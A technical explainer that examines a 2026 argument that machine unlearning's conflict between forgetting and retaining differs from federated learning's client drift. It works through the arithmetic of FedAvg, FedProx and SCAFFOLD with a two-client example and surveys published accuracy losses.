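# Catastrophic forgetting in machine unlearning compared with client drift in federated learning

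## The two problems and the claim that compares them

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data from a model while preserving the model's other abilities. Federated learning lets many parties, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. Both are difficult because a single model has to meet several demands at once. Unlearning procedures often destroy abilities that they should have kept, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Federated learning suffers from client drift, in which each party's training moves the model in a different direction because the parties' data differ, and the combined model can miss the one that would suit the group best.

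The two problems are similar enough that methods built for one are obviously appealing for the other. But a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) argued that the two conflicts differ in kind. The argument depends on terms that need exact definitions.

### Losses, gradients and the removal of data

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts; θ stands for all of them together. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the model does on some set of examples, lower being better. The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way,

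θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the learning rate, or step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on small batches of examples. With the sign reversed the step becomes gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at the examples on purpose. Several unlearning methods do exactly that.

Unlearning starts with a trained model and a request to remove the influence of part of its training data. That part is called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) explain in *Federated Unlearning* that the request may come from a person who invokes the European right to erasure, or from the model's provider, who has found malicious examples in the data. The obvious response is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. Unlearning methods are usually judged against this retrained model, because the forget set had no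 influence on it. These methods are needed because retraining takes a lot of computation, and for large language models a prohibitive amount.

An unlearned model, then, should be about the same as the retrained one. Romandini and colleagues give "about the same" a precise meaning. Let g be any function that an attacker might use to read information out of a model's weights. Training involves chance, so g yields a distribution of results for each kind of model, and the condition is

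KL(g(unlearned), g(retrained)) < ε,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and ε is a small threshold. At zero the two models are indistinguishable.

A model that has forgotten some data can still classify that data correctly. *DualOptim* (2025) gives an example on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network retrained without a random tenth of the training images classified 94.61 percent of those missing images correctly, compared with 94.25 percent of the ordinary test images. A network that has seen thousands of other frogs will recognize a deleted one. The retrained network is the standard for unlearning, so a method that drove accuracy on the missing images to zero would badly overshoot it.

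In practice most methods do not aim at the retrained model directly. They work with two losses, and Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, the ICML paper, write the task as

minimize L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ).

The first term falls as the model forgets the forget set, and its form varies by method. Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss with a minus sign. Other methods train the model to answer with a stock refusal such as "I don't know", or to spread its probability evenly over possible next words. The second term is typically an ordinary training loss on the retain set. All of these losses are stand-ins for closeness to the retrained model, so a model can have a low total loss and still be far from it.

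### Catastrophic forgetting before and after unlearning

The phrase "catastrophic forgetting" is older than machine unlearning. It goes back to experiments that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 that include a two. Within one to five passes over the new problems, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100 percent to 20. After five more passes it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth pass the network answered none of them correctly.

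People also lose old material when they learn new material, but gradually. French attributes the network's abrupt loss to its storing everything it has learned in a single set of weights, the same feature that lets networks generalize. Training on the first set of sums moves the weights to values that work for those sums. Training on the second set then changes those values, with no guarantee that the new ones still work for the first set. In continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, catastrophic forgetting still means this abrupt loss. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) uses the term this way and credits McCloskey and Cohen.

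Unlearning is meant to remove some knowledge, so "catastrophic forgetting" has to refer only to the loss that nobody asked for, whereas the 1989 network's loss of arithmetic was all unwanted. Romandini and colleagues use the term when an unlearning algorithm also removes knowledge the model should retain. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, reserve it for a wholesale collapse of performance, typically after a long series of deletion requests. They call the collapse reversible if a little further training restores the model and irreversible if it does not. In all these uses, further updates cause a large, unwanted loss of earlier abilities. In unlearning, "unwanted" means beyond what the request covered.

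Zhong and colleagues observed such a loss when they tried to make Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, forget 20 real people and refuse to answer questions about them. When they minimized the sum of the two training losses directly, the model's score on questions about other people fell from 61.45 to 27.38. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 50.93 to 7.58. The model had largely stopped answering factual questions, including those about people it was not meant to forget. Its score on school mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 76.12 to 74.32.

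### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and its basic algorithm, FedAvg. Suppose there are K participants, or clients, and client k holds n_k of the n training examples. Let F_k(θ) be the average loss on that client's examples. The objective is the weighted sum

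f(θ) = Σ_k (n_k/n) F_k(θ),

which is just the average loss over all n examples, as if they sat in one place.

In each round of FedAvg, the server sends the current parameters to a random subset of the clients. Each of these clients splits its own data into batches and runs gradient descent on them, often for several passes. It then sends the resulting parameters, but not the data, back to the server. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples, and starts the next round from that average.

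If every client took part and made only a single step on all its data, this would be ordinary gradient descent in disguise, because

Σ_k (n_k/n)(θ − η∇F_k(θ)) = θ − η∇f(θ).

The clients take many steps instead because communication is the bottleneck. A phone has spare computing power but a slow and intermittent connection, and McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the single-step version. With more than one step, the equation above no longer holds exactly, and how much that matters depends largely on how similar the clients are.

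If each client held a random sample of the examples, its loss F_k would equal f on average. Such data are called independent and identically distributed (IID). Data are non-IID when the clients' distributions differ, and then F_k may be an arbitrarily poor approximation of f. The recent paper *FedHST* lists the ways clients can differ: how often each label occurs, the features of the examples, how labels depend on features, and the quantity of data.

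*FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) assembles medical datasets that are still divided as they were when collected. In one, the task is to predict which of 740 patients have heart disease, with 303 patients from Cleveland, 261 from a Hungarian hospital, 130 from Long Beach and 46 from a Swiss hospital. Age, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate are distributed differently at each hospital, so a hospital training alone would tend to settle on parameters that suit its own patients. In a FedAvg round with all four, Cleveland's parameters would make up about 41 percent of the average and the Swiss hospital's about 6 percent.

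Client drift occurs when each client's model moves toward its own optimum during local training, which pulls the average of these models away from the optimum of the global objective f.

### The argument in four premises

The ICML paper is named after DualOptim+, its optimizer for unlearning in language models. Optimizers commonly keep a running average of past gradients to steady their steps. DualOptim+ keeps one average shared by the forgetting and retaining losses, plus a separate correction for each loss. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a similar algorithm against client drift, which combines a direction common to all clients with a correction for each one. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the likeness and explain in an appendix why their problem is still different, before they try adapted federated methods on an unlearning task.

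The explanation takes up only a few sentences. Laid out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Federated clients share one objective. Client drift, which non-IID data cause, is a failure to reach it.
2. Unlearning has two objectives, to forget and to retain, and their losses are often "diametrically opposed".
3. This opposition leads to catastrophic forgetting, which is the main bottleneck in unlearning.
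4. Catastrophic forgetting is not a central concern in standard federated learning.

The conclusion is that unlearning faces a different and harder conflict. "Harder" is an interpretation, since the appendix doesn't use the word and the paper's main text states only that the two tasks have distinct objectives. However, the first two premises would be enough to show a difference. The other two describe a kind of damage that is central to one problem and marginal to the other, and they seem to serve no purpose unless they are meant to show that unlearning's conflict is worse.

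The premises are also of different sorts, so different evidence bears on them. The first two concern the objectives themselves. Taken literally, "diametrically opposed" means that the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, so that any small step that lowers one raises the other. A weaker reading asks only for gradient conflict, a negative inner product:

∇L_forget(θ) · ∇L_retain(θ) < 0.

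When gradients conflict, a small enough plain descent step on either loss raises the other, but some directions lower both. The third premise is causal, so supporting it requires showing that the opposition causes the damage, rather than something else, such as a learning rate that is too high. The fourth premise, as worded, describes what federated learning researchers worry about, which may differ from what happens inside federated models. The words "often" in the second premise and "standard" in the fourth allow exceptions.

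### What "harder" could mean

On one interpretation, unlearning is harder because no joint optimum exists. A joint optimum can mean a single θ that minimizes every loss at once (the strict sense) or one that minimizes their sum (the loose sense). The functions (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² have no joint optimum in the strict sense, because one is lowest at 1 and the other at −1, but their sum has a minimum at 0. A sum may have no minimum if one of its terms can fall without limit. The first two premises concern this sense of "harder", and a fair comparison has to use the same definition of joint optimum for federated clients and unlearning losses.

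Premises three and four are more about the size of the damage, and the published figures for both problems vary widely. In *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction*, regional differences within Ghana reduced FedAvg's performance by 2.21 percent, which the study contrasts with a figure of 55 percent for artificially divided CIFAR-10 images. For unlearning, Xu and colleagues tested six methods on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model. After one request at the lowest learning rate, four of the methods had reduced accuracy on the retain set by less than one percentage point, while plain gradient ascent had reduced it by 11.5 points. After a hundred requests at ten times that learning rate, gradient ascent had reduced accuracy from 65.5 percent to zero. To say which problem does more damage, one must first choose which federated split to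 compare with which unlearning request. The baselines also differ, since a federated model is naturally compared with one trained on the pooled data, and an unlearned model with the retrained one.

Mathematical guarantees, which the appendix does not mention, are another natural measure of difficulty. Federated learning has a fair number of them. In *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that FedAvg's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps, provided that the losses are smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The learning rate must also decrease during training, because with a fixed rate η the solution can stay a distance of order η from the optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD converges however much the clients differ. The counterpart in unlearning would be a proof that the divergence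 from the retrained model stays below ε. Xu and colleagues observe that most studies of unlearning in language models rely on empirical proxies instead.

It is harder to tell whether a method has worked in unlearning than in federated learning. A federated model has a stated objective, and the clients can test the model on data they have held back. An unlearned model should be compared with one retrained without the deleted data, but unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining, so researchers use proxies, which can mislead. Xu and colleagues applied a hundred deletion requests to Yi-6B at two learning rates, using gradient ascent with a penalty meant to protect the retain set. Accuracy ended at 9.1 percent on the forget set and 6.2 percent on the retain set at the lower rate, and at 9.0 and 6.2 percent at the higher rate. After brief fine-tuning, the lower-rate model recovered to 81.1 and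 64.8 percent, about where it had been before any unlearning, while the higher-rate model stayed below 2 percent on both sets. The accuracies measured before fine-tuning did not reveal this difference.

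## Client drift when clients hold different data

A model with a single parameter, w, is enough to show how client drift arises. Suppose two clients hold the same number of examples and have the losses

F_A(w) = ½w² and F_B(w) = 2(w − 1)².

Client A's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client B's at w = 1. Their gradients are w and 4(w − 1), which cancel at w = 0.8, so the average loss f is lowest there. This shared optimum is nearer to 1 because B's loss curves four times as sharply as A's.

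Now run FedAvg with a step size of 0.1. Each local step multiplies A's distance from its own optimum by 0.9, and B's distance from its own by 0.6. If both start a round at w, then after E steps A is at 0.9^E w and B is at 1 + 0.6^E (w − 1). The server averages the two:

w_new = ½[0.9^E w + 1 + 0.6^E (w − 1)].

Training settles where w_new equals w, which is at

w = (1 − 0.6^E) / [(1 − 0.9^E) + (1 − 0.6^E)].

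With one local step per round, this is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is the correct value. With ten steps, it is about 0.604. As E grows, both powers approach zero and the result approaches 0.5, halfway between the clients' own optima.

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Summed loss there | Remaining distance to that point after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.402 | 58.5% |
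| 5 | 0.692 | 0.429 | 33.4% |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.496 | 17.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0% |

This happens because B nearly reaches its own optimum before its local steps end. In a single step, B covers 40 percent of the way to its optimum and A only 10 percent, so the average reflects B's steeper loss. In ten steps, B covers 99.4 percent and A 65 percent, so B loses most of its extra influence on the average. If the two losses curved equally, FedAvg would settle at the right point, which would then be 0.5, however many local steps the clients took. In this example, FedAvg settles at the wrong point only if the clients' curvatures differ as well as their optima.

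The last column shows the early advantage of the ten-step version. Starting from w = 0, it is closer to 0.8 than the one-step version for the first four rounds, and the one-step version becomes closer in the fifth. Some drift may therefore be acceptable when communication is limited and training is short.

At the shared optimum, A's gradient is +0.8 and B's is −0.8. The weighted gradients cancel in this way at the minimum of any smooth sum of client losses. Unless all the gradients are zero, two clients' gradients must therefore point in exactly opposite directions, and with more than two clients, at least one pair must have a negative inner product, which is gradient conflict as defined earlier. The "diametrically opposed" losses in the ICML argument about unlearning thus have a counterpart in federated learning at the optimum that training is meant to reach, so opposed gradients alone cannot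 distinguish the two problems.

### How different the clients are, and what it costs in rounds

The name "client drift" comes from Karimireddy and colleagues, who credit Zhao and others with first observing the effect in experiments. To measure how far the clients differ, they use two constants, G and B, such that at every w

average of ‖∇F_k(w)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(w)‖².

At the shared optimum, ∇f is zero, so G must be large enough to bound the individual clients' remaining gradients. In the example, G must be at least 0.8. For IID clients, G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

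A related measure divides the left side by ‖∇f(w)‖² instead. Yashwanth, Nayak and colleagues (2023) use this ratio in *Adaptive Self-Distillation for Minimizing Client Drift in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. It equals 1 where all the clients' gradients agree. In the example, it is 2 at w = 0 and grows without limit near 0.8, where the denominator vanishes. Their theory assumes that the ratio stays bounded, which requires every client's gradient to vanish at the shared optimum and excludes even these two parabolas.

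Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the slowdown occurs even without noise, when every client takes part and computes exact gradients. For any positive G, there are strongly convex losses on which FedAvg with two or more local steps still has an error of at least order G²/R² after R rounds. Cutting such an error to a hundredth takes ten times as many rounds. Ordinary gradient descent on losses of this kind, by contrast, removes a fixed share of the remaining distance each round (a quarter, in the example).

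That result lets the step size be as small as one likes. With a fixed step size, FedAvg can stop short of the optimum, and the shortfall depends on the number of local steps too. In the regression problem that Li and colleagues used to prove this, it is at least of order η(E − 1), again with exact gradients. The two-client example behaves the same way. Expanding its formula for small η gives

0.8 − w ≈ 0.24 η(E − 1).

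With ten local steps, FedAvg settles at 0.778 with a step size of 0.01 and at 0.798 with a step size of 0.001. This is why it needs shrinking steps on non-IID data. When the steps are tiny, a client's parameters hardly move during a round, so its ten gradients are all close to the gradient at the starting point, and averaging the clients' movements gives nearly the same result as one larger gradient step on f. A schedule that starts with large steps and shrinks them in proportion to 1/t, as in the proof by Li and colleagues, eventually removes the error. But small steps make slow progress, so training needs more rounds, which offsets some of the communication saved by local training. Li and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds first falls and then rises as the number of local steps, E, increases, so an intermediate E is best.

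The dependence on local steps carries over from parabolas to neural networks, at least in part. In *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models*, Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that drift increased with the number of local steps in a recurrent architecture that some recent language models use in place of the transformer.

### The measured loss of accuracy

The best-known early measurements are by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. They divided each of three datasets among ten clients and compared FedAvg with centralized training. The two were about equally accurate when every client had all ten classes in equal proportion. When each client had only one class, FedAvg's accuracy was up to 11.3 percentage points lower on handwritten digits, 51.3 on CIFAR-10 and 54.5 on recordings of ten spoken keywords. With two classes per client,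 the largest losses were 2.4, 15.6 and 15.1 points, respectively.

The very large accuracy losses occur when the skew is extreme. Zhao and colleagues varied the skew gradually, measuring it as the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between a class's share of a client's data and its share of the overall data. A client with only one of ten equally common classes scores 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, the maximum. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.0 percent at a score of 0, 78.2 percent at 1.08, 69.1 percent at 1.62 and 44.0 percent at 1.8.

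Seven years later, Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger benchmark, *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*. They used 30 clients and measured skew by the Hellinger distance between the clients' label distributions, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. Accuracy declined noticeably at distances above 0.5 and steeply above 0.75.

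| Dataset | Centralized training | FedAvg, distance 0 | FedAvg, distance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 70.5% | 66.1% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 90.9% | 90.7% | 80.4% |
| PhysioNet 2020 (heart recordings) | 63.7% | 58.0% | 41.4% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 95.6% | 95.0% | 59.1% |

Client differences account for only part of the gap between the outer columns. On CIFAR-10 and PhysioNet, FedAvg was already 4 to 6 points behind when the clients' label distributions were identical. The kind of difference also matters. When Jimenez and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images so that clients differed in image features but not in labels, accuracy stayed at about 66 percent at every level of skew. All these runs had 40 rounds, and skewed clients needed more rounds to approach their best accuracy (15 instead of 5 on CIFAR-10), so longer training might recover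 some of the lost accuracy.

Researchers create most of these splits artificially, by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. More applied studies tend to report smaller losses. In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a medical benchmark, federated models were typically within 1 to 1.5 percent of centralized ones and sometimes outperformed them, but the best federated algorithm was nearly 7 percent behind on one collection of chest X-rays. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), an activity recognition study, reports an accuracy of 0.81 for the shared model, 0.08 below centralized training.

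### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the experiments above started from random parameters. Unlearning always starts from a trained model, so it is fairer to compare it with federated training that also starts from one.

In *Where to Begin?*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared training from random and pretrained parameters on four image and text datasets. Pretraining considerably narrowed the gap between IID and non-IID clients, and it let clients train locally for longer without hurting the final accuracy. The clients' updates were almost at right angles to one another when training started from random parameters, but were more alike when it started from pretrained ones.

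Curvature may be part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training was 662 for the pretrained network and 4,843 for the randomly initialized one. In the two-client example, dividing both curvatures by seven has the same effect as dividing the step size by seven, and ten local steps then lead to about 0.77 instead of 0.604. The analogy is loose because a network's curvature changes during training, but the direction of the effect is right.

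Later results mostly agree that pretraining helps, especially when the skew is strong. In *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025), pretraining on other image datasets helped most on the most skewed split of CIFAR-10. In *FedLWS* (2025), FedAvg starting from a pretrained network reached 91.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under mild skew and 86.7 percent under strong skew. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.8 and 64.0 percent. These drops of about 3 to 5 points are much smaller than the collapses reported in 2018.

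The quality of pretraining also seems to matter. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) divided 40 simulated robot tasks among eight clients, with no task in common. π0.5, a model pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, succeeded in 97.5 percent of trials after federated fine-tuning and 97.0 percent after centralized fine-tuning. SmolVLA, pretrained on roughly 100 hours, succeeded in 75.25 percent after federated fine-tuning and 90 percent after centralized. Duan and colleagues argue that averaging works only while the clients stay close to their common starting point, and that a weakly pretrained model has to move far from it to learn its tasks. This is plausible and fits the arithmetic above, but SmolVLA is also about a seventh of the size of π0.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

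Some pretrained models still do poorly when clients hold different data. Zhao and colleagues found in 2018 that a trained CIFAR-10 network got worse when FedAvg continued its training on clients with skewed data. Jimenez and colleagues tested two pretrained networks in which the clients trained only the last layers, and under extreme skew both did worse than a small network trained from scratch. In *Task-Aware Federated Fine-Tuning for MoE-based Large Language Models* (2026), a pretrained language model's score on school mathematics problems after FedAvg fell from 0.664 to 0.513 as the clients became more different. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026), on forecasting electricity demand, warns that too much pretraining on data unlike the clients' own can give the model a poor starting point. The strongly pretrained π0.5 lost nothing in simulation, but on physical robot arms it did much worse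 after federated training than after centralized training, succeeding in 55.0 percent of trials compared with 70.8 percent for two sites, and 43.3 percent compared with 67.8 percent for three.

Pretraining usually makes drift smaller, then, but nobody should count on it to make drift negligible.

### When clients label the same inputs differently

In all the label-skew experiments, a single model can work well for every client. A client with only frogs and a client with only trucks can both use a network that recognizes frogs and trucks. Drift means that training fails to find such a network. The first premise of the ICML argument describes this situation. A large enough network may remove the problem in principle. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) proves that FedAvg becomes equivalent to centralized gradient descent as the network's width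 goes to infinity.

A harder test for the premise is a case where the clients disagree. Suppose two hospitals hold identical sets of borderline scans. Hospital A follows a guideline under which they all count as diseased, and hospital B follows one under which they all count as healthy. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to "diseased". With the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the hospitals' losses are

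F_A = −ln p and F_B = −ln(1 − p).

Their sum is smallest at p = ½, where each hospital has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is no better than chance. Either hospital could have brought its own loss close to zero by training alone. If the model has to choose one label, it is always right for one hospital and always wrong for the other. Unequal datasets make the result worse for the hospital with fewer scans. If A has three times as many scans as B, the optimum moves to p = 0.75, where A's loss is 0.29 and B's is 1.39, twice B's loss at p = ½.

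FedAvg works well in the equal-sized case. If p is written as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and training starts from θ = 0, Hospital A's local steps raise θ by exactly as much as B's lower it, so the average stays at the optimum however many steps they take. Methods like FedProx and SCAFFOLD therefore have no drift to correct. Pooling the scans would not help either, since centralized training has the same minimum.

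Li and colleagues define a quantity that picks out this kind of trouble, namely the lowest value of the shared loss minus the weighted average of the clients' own lowest losses:

Γ = f* − Σ_k (n_k/n) F_k*.

Γ is used to measure how non-IID the data are. For the two equal hospitals, Γ is 0.69 but there is no drift. For the one-class clients of 2018, Γ would be close to zero if the network were big enough to fit all the training images, yet those clients lost up to 51 points on CIFAR-10. Either Γ or drift can be large when the other is zero, because Γ is the loss added by making all clients share one model, while drift is the further error added by training that model in separate places.

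The first premise passes this test, but only in a weak form. The hospitals do share one objective, and it has an optimum in the loose sense. But any set of losses can be added together, including the forgetting and retaining losses in unlearning, which Zhong and colleagues write as a sum. A common objective of this kind is therefore no evidence that the parties' interests agree. The federated sum does differ from an unlearning loss that can decrease without limit, because none of the hospitals' losses can go below zero.

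Hospitals with incompatible guidelines arguably should not share a model, and such cases are arguably not "standard" federated learning. One alternative is for clients to keep part of the model to themselves. When Duan and colleagues let each client keep its own version of the part of SmolVLA that controls movement, success on the clients' own tasks rose from 75.25 to 85.75 percent. However, the clients improved by giving up the single shared model that the premise is about, since the part left on the server no longer worked as a model for everyone and scored zero.

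It can also be hard to tell whether clients really disagree. The physical robot arms were all the same product, but the sites had calibrated them differently, and the operators had different habits. At two of the sites, the recorded commands for one wrist joint lay on opposite sides of zero, with no overlap. Without information about the site, these would appear to be contradictory labels for similar movements. But centralized training on the same demonstrations did much better than FedAvg, so the contradiction cannot have been complete. The camera images probably revealed the site, and a model trained on all the data at once could learn which commands belonged to which arm. Training on a single client's data gave its model no reason to learn the distinction. If so, a good shared model existed, but FedAvg failed to find it.

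## What FedProx and SCAFFOLD correct

FedProx and SCAFFOLD are two of the best-known methods that modify FedAvg to reduce client drift. FedProx adds a penalty that grows as a client's parameters move away from the model the server sent. SCAFFOLD adjusts each client's gradients to resemble the average gradient of all clients. For clients A and B, whose average loss is lowest at w = 0.8, FedProx ends closer to 0.8 than FedAvg does, and SCAFFOLD reaches it.

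### FedProx and unfinished work

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, gave each client a modified loss to minimize:

h_k(w) = F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖².

The added part is the proximal term. Its anchor, w_t, is the global model at the start of the round, and μ sets the term's strength. A round of FedProx has four steps.

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them w_t.
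2. Each of these clients reduces h_k by gradient descent, or by any other method, for as long as it has time.
3. It sends back whatever parameters it has reached.
4. The server averages these parameters, and the average becomes the next anchor.

The gradient of the proximal term is μ(w − w_t), which is zero at the start of a round and grows in proportion to the client's distance from w_t. Since w_t changes every round, the term limits how far a client moves in one round but not how far the global model moves over all of training. With μ = 0 and equal work for every client, FedProx is the same as FedAvg.

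The third step matters because phones differ in speed, battery and connection. Under FedAvg, the server commonly drops clients that miss the deadline. FedProx keeps their partial results, and its theory describes the amount of work by a number γ between 0 and 1. A client's result w_k is γ-inexact if

‖∇h_k(w_k)‖ ≤ γ‖∇h_k(w_t)‖.

At γ = 0 the client has solved its local problem exactly, and at γ = 1 it may have done no work. The value of γ can vary by client and by round.

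Accepting partial work from clients A and B helps more when combined with a proximal term. Suppose A has time for only one step of size 0.1 per round, while B completes ten. If the server always drops A, the model settles at B's own optimum, 1. If the server averages A's single step with B's ten, the model settles at about 0.909, still too close to B's optimum. Adding a proximal term with μ = 10 brings the model to 0.741, because B's later steps now add almost nothing to its progress.

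### When FedProx is guaranteed to make progress

The convergence theorem measures how much the clients differ by the ratio already worked out for clients A and B, the average of ‖∇F_k‖² divided by ‖∇f‖². Let D² be an upper bound on this ratio at w_t. Let L bound how fast any client's gradient changes, and let L₋ bound how sharply any client's loss curves downward (zero for bowl-shaped losses). S is the number of clients in a round. The theorem requires μ̄ = μ − L₋ to be positive, and also

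ρ = 1/μ − γD/μ − √2·D(1+γ)/(μ̄√S) − LD(1+γ)/(μ̄μ) − L(1+γ)²D²/(2μ̄²) − LD²(1+γ)²(2√(2S) + 2)/(μ̄²S) > 0.

Each round then lowers the global loss on average:

E[f(w_{t+1})] ≤ f(w_t) − ρ‖∇f(w_t)‖².

The pull toward the anchor must be strong compared with the curvature of the losses and the differences between clients. The clients must also solve their local problems accurately enough (γD < 1), and the server must sample enough clients (D < √S).

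This is a demanding condition. If A and B both take part in every round, the terms containing S drop out, and with exact local solutions the rest reduces to μ > 4D + 2D². At w = 0, where D² = 2, μ has to exceed 9.7. Since D grows without limit as w approaches 0.8, no fixed μ satisfies the condition all the way to the optimum. The theorem therefore guarantees only that FedProx reaches a region where ‖∇f‖² is below some tolerance, and Li, Sahu and colleagues point out that a tighter tolerance requires a larger μ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since FedProx makes progress from w = 0 even with μ = 1.

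Where FedProx stops in this example is easy to work out. When both clients solve their local problems exactly, A ends the round at μw_t/(1 + μ) and B at (4 + μw_t)/(4 + μ). The average equals w_t at

w = 4(1 + μ)/(8 + 5μ).

| μ | FedProx settles at | Summed loss there | Remaining distance to that point after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.485 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.759 | 0.404 | 81% |
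| 100 | 0.795 | 0.400 | 98% |

The shortfall from 0.8 is 2.4/(8 + 5μ), which approaches zero only as μ grows without limit. For large μ, each client moves by roughly ∇F_k/μ, which is one gradient step of size 1/μ. FedProx therefore approaches 0.8 by becoming ordinary gradient descent with a step so small that the model hardly moves in a round. FedAvg with a single local step of size 0.1 does better than FedProx at μ = 10, because it closes 25 percent of the remaining distance each round instead of 19 percent and settles at exactly 0.8.

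Li, Sahu and colleagues give convergence rates for FedProx that are no better than those of distributed gradient descent without local training, and they say that FedProx can do worse on non-IID data.

### SCAFFOLD's control variates

SCAFFOLD has no penalty. In Karimireddy and colleagues' algorithm, each client stores a control variate c_k, an estimate of its own gradient near the global model, and the server stores their average, c. A local step becomes

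w ← w − η(∇F_k(w) − c_k + c).

Subtracting c_k removes the client's usual direction, and adding c puts everyone's average direction in its place.

After its local steps, the client updates c_k. It can compute its gradient afresh at w_t, which costs an extra pass over its data. The cheaper option is

c_k ← c_k − c + (w_t − w_k)/(ηE),

where E is the number of local steps. The right-hand side works out to the average of the uncorrected gradients that the client has just computed along the way.

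At w = 0.8, accurate control variates equal the clients' gradients, 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, and c is zero. A's corrected gradient is 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 0, and B's is also zero, so neither client moves, however many steps it takes. At any other w, accurate control variates move both clients in the direction of −∇f, which moves the average too, so training can converge only to w = 0.8.

When w and all control variates start at zero, SCAFFOLD's first round is the same as FedAvg's. With ten local steps of size 0.1 and the control variate update that takes less computation, the global model moves to 0.497, 0.685, 0.757, 0.784 and 0.794 over the first five rounds.

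| Method | After five rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, one local step | 0.610 | 0.800 |
| FedAvg, ten local steps | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| FedProx, μ = 10, exact local solutions | 0.491 | 0.759 |
| SCAFFOLD, ten local steps | 0.794 | 0.800 |

Even with the right fixed point, training may not converge to it. Suppose B's loss curved eight times as sharply as A's instead of four, and both clients minimized their corrected losses exactly, using fresh gradients for the control variates. The shared optimum would be at 0.889. Control variates measured at w = 0 would send A to 4 and B to 0.5, for an average of 2.25, which is further from the optimum than the starting point. Each later round would overshoot by more.

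Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem excludes this by capping the local step size in inverse proportion to the number of local steps. Under that cap, the number of rounds SCAFFOLD needs does not depend on G, which measures the client differences that slow FedAvg. For quadratic losses, they also proved that extra local steps save rounds, up to a limit set by how much the clients' curvatures differ. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) shows that with noisy gradients, the parameters and control variates keep fluctuating, but their distribution converges to a single stationary one. It also proves that, for a range of step sizes, SCAFFOLD speeds up in proportion to the number of clients.

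SCAFFOLD has to send its control variates along with the model, which doubles communication in the usual implementation. For a small CIFAR-10 network, for instance, it rises from 2.73 to 5.46 megabytes per round. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) gives an equivalent version in which clients upload one set of numbers instead of two, though they still download both.

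### The original experiments

Li, Sahu and colleagues tested FedProx on synthetic data and four real datasets: handwritten digits, handwritten letters, tweets (one client per account) and Shakespeare (one client per speaking role). In each round, the server selected ten clients, which trained for up to 20 epochs (passes over their local data). To imitate slow devices, the researchers had 0, 50 or 90 percent of the selected clients complete only a random part of that training. With 90 percent slow clients, FedProx's accuracy was on average 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's.

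The proximal term accounts for only part of FedProx's 22-point gain over FedAvg, because FedProx also kept the partial work of slow clients. FedAvg dropped those clients, so in that setting it was learning from one client in ten. Li, Sahu and colleagues also ran FedProx with μ = 0, which removes the proximal penalty but keeps the partial work, and this alone made training faster and more stable. A positive μ improved training further and made some diverging runs converge, even without slow clients.

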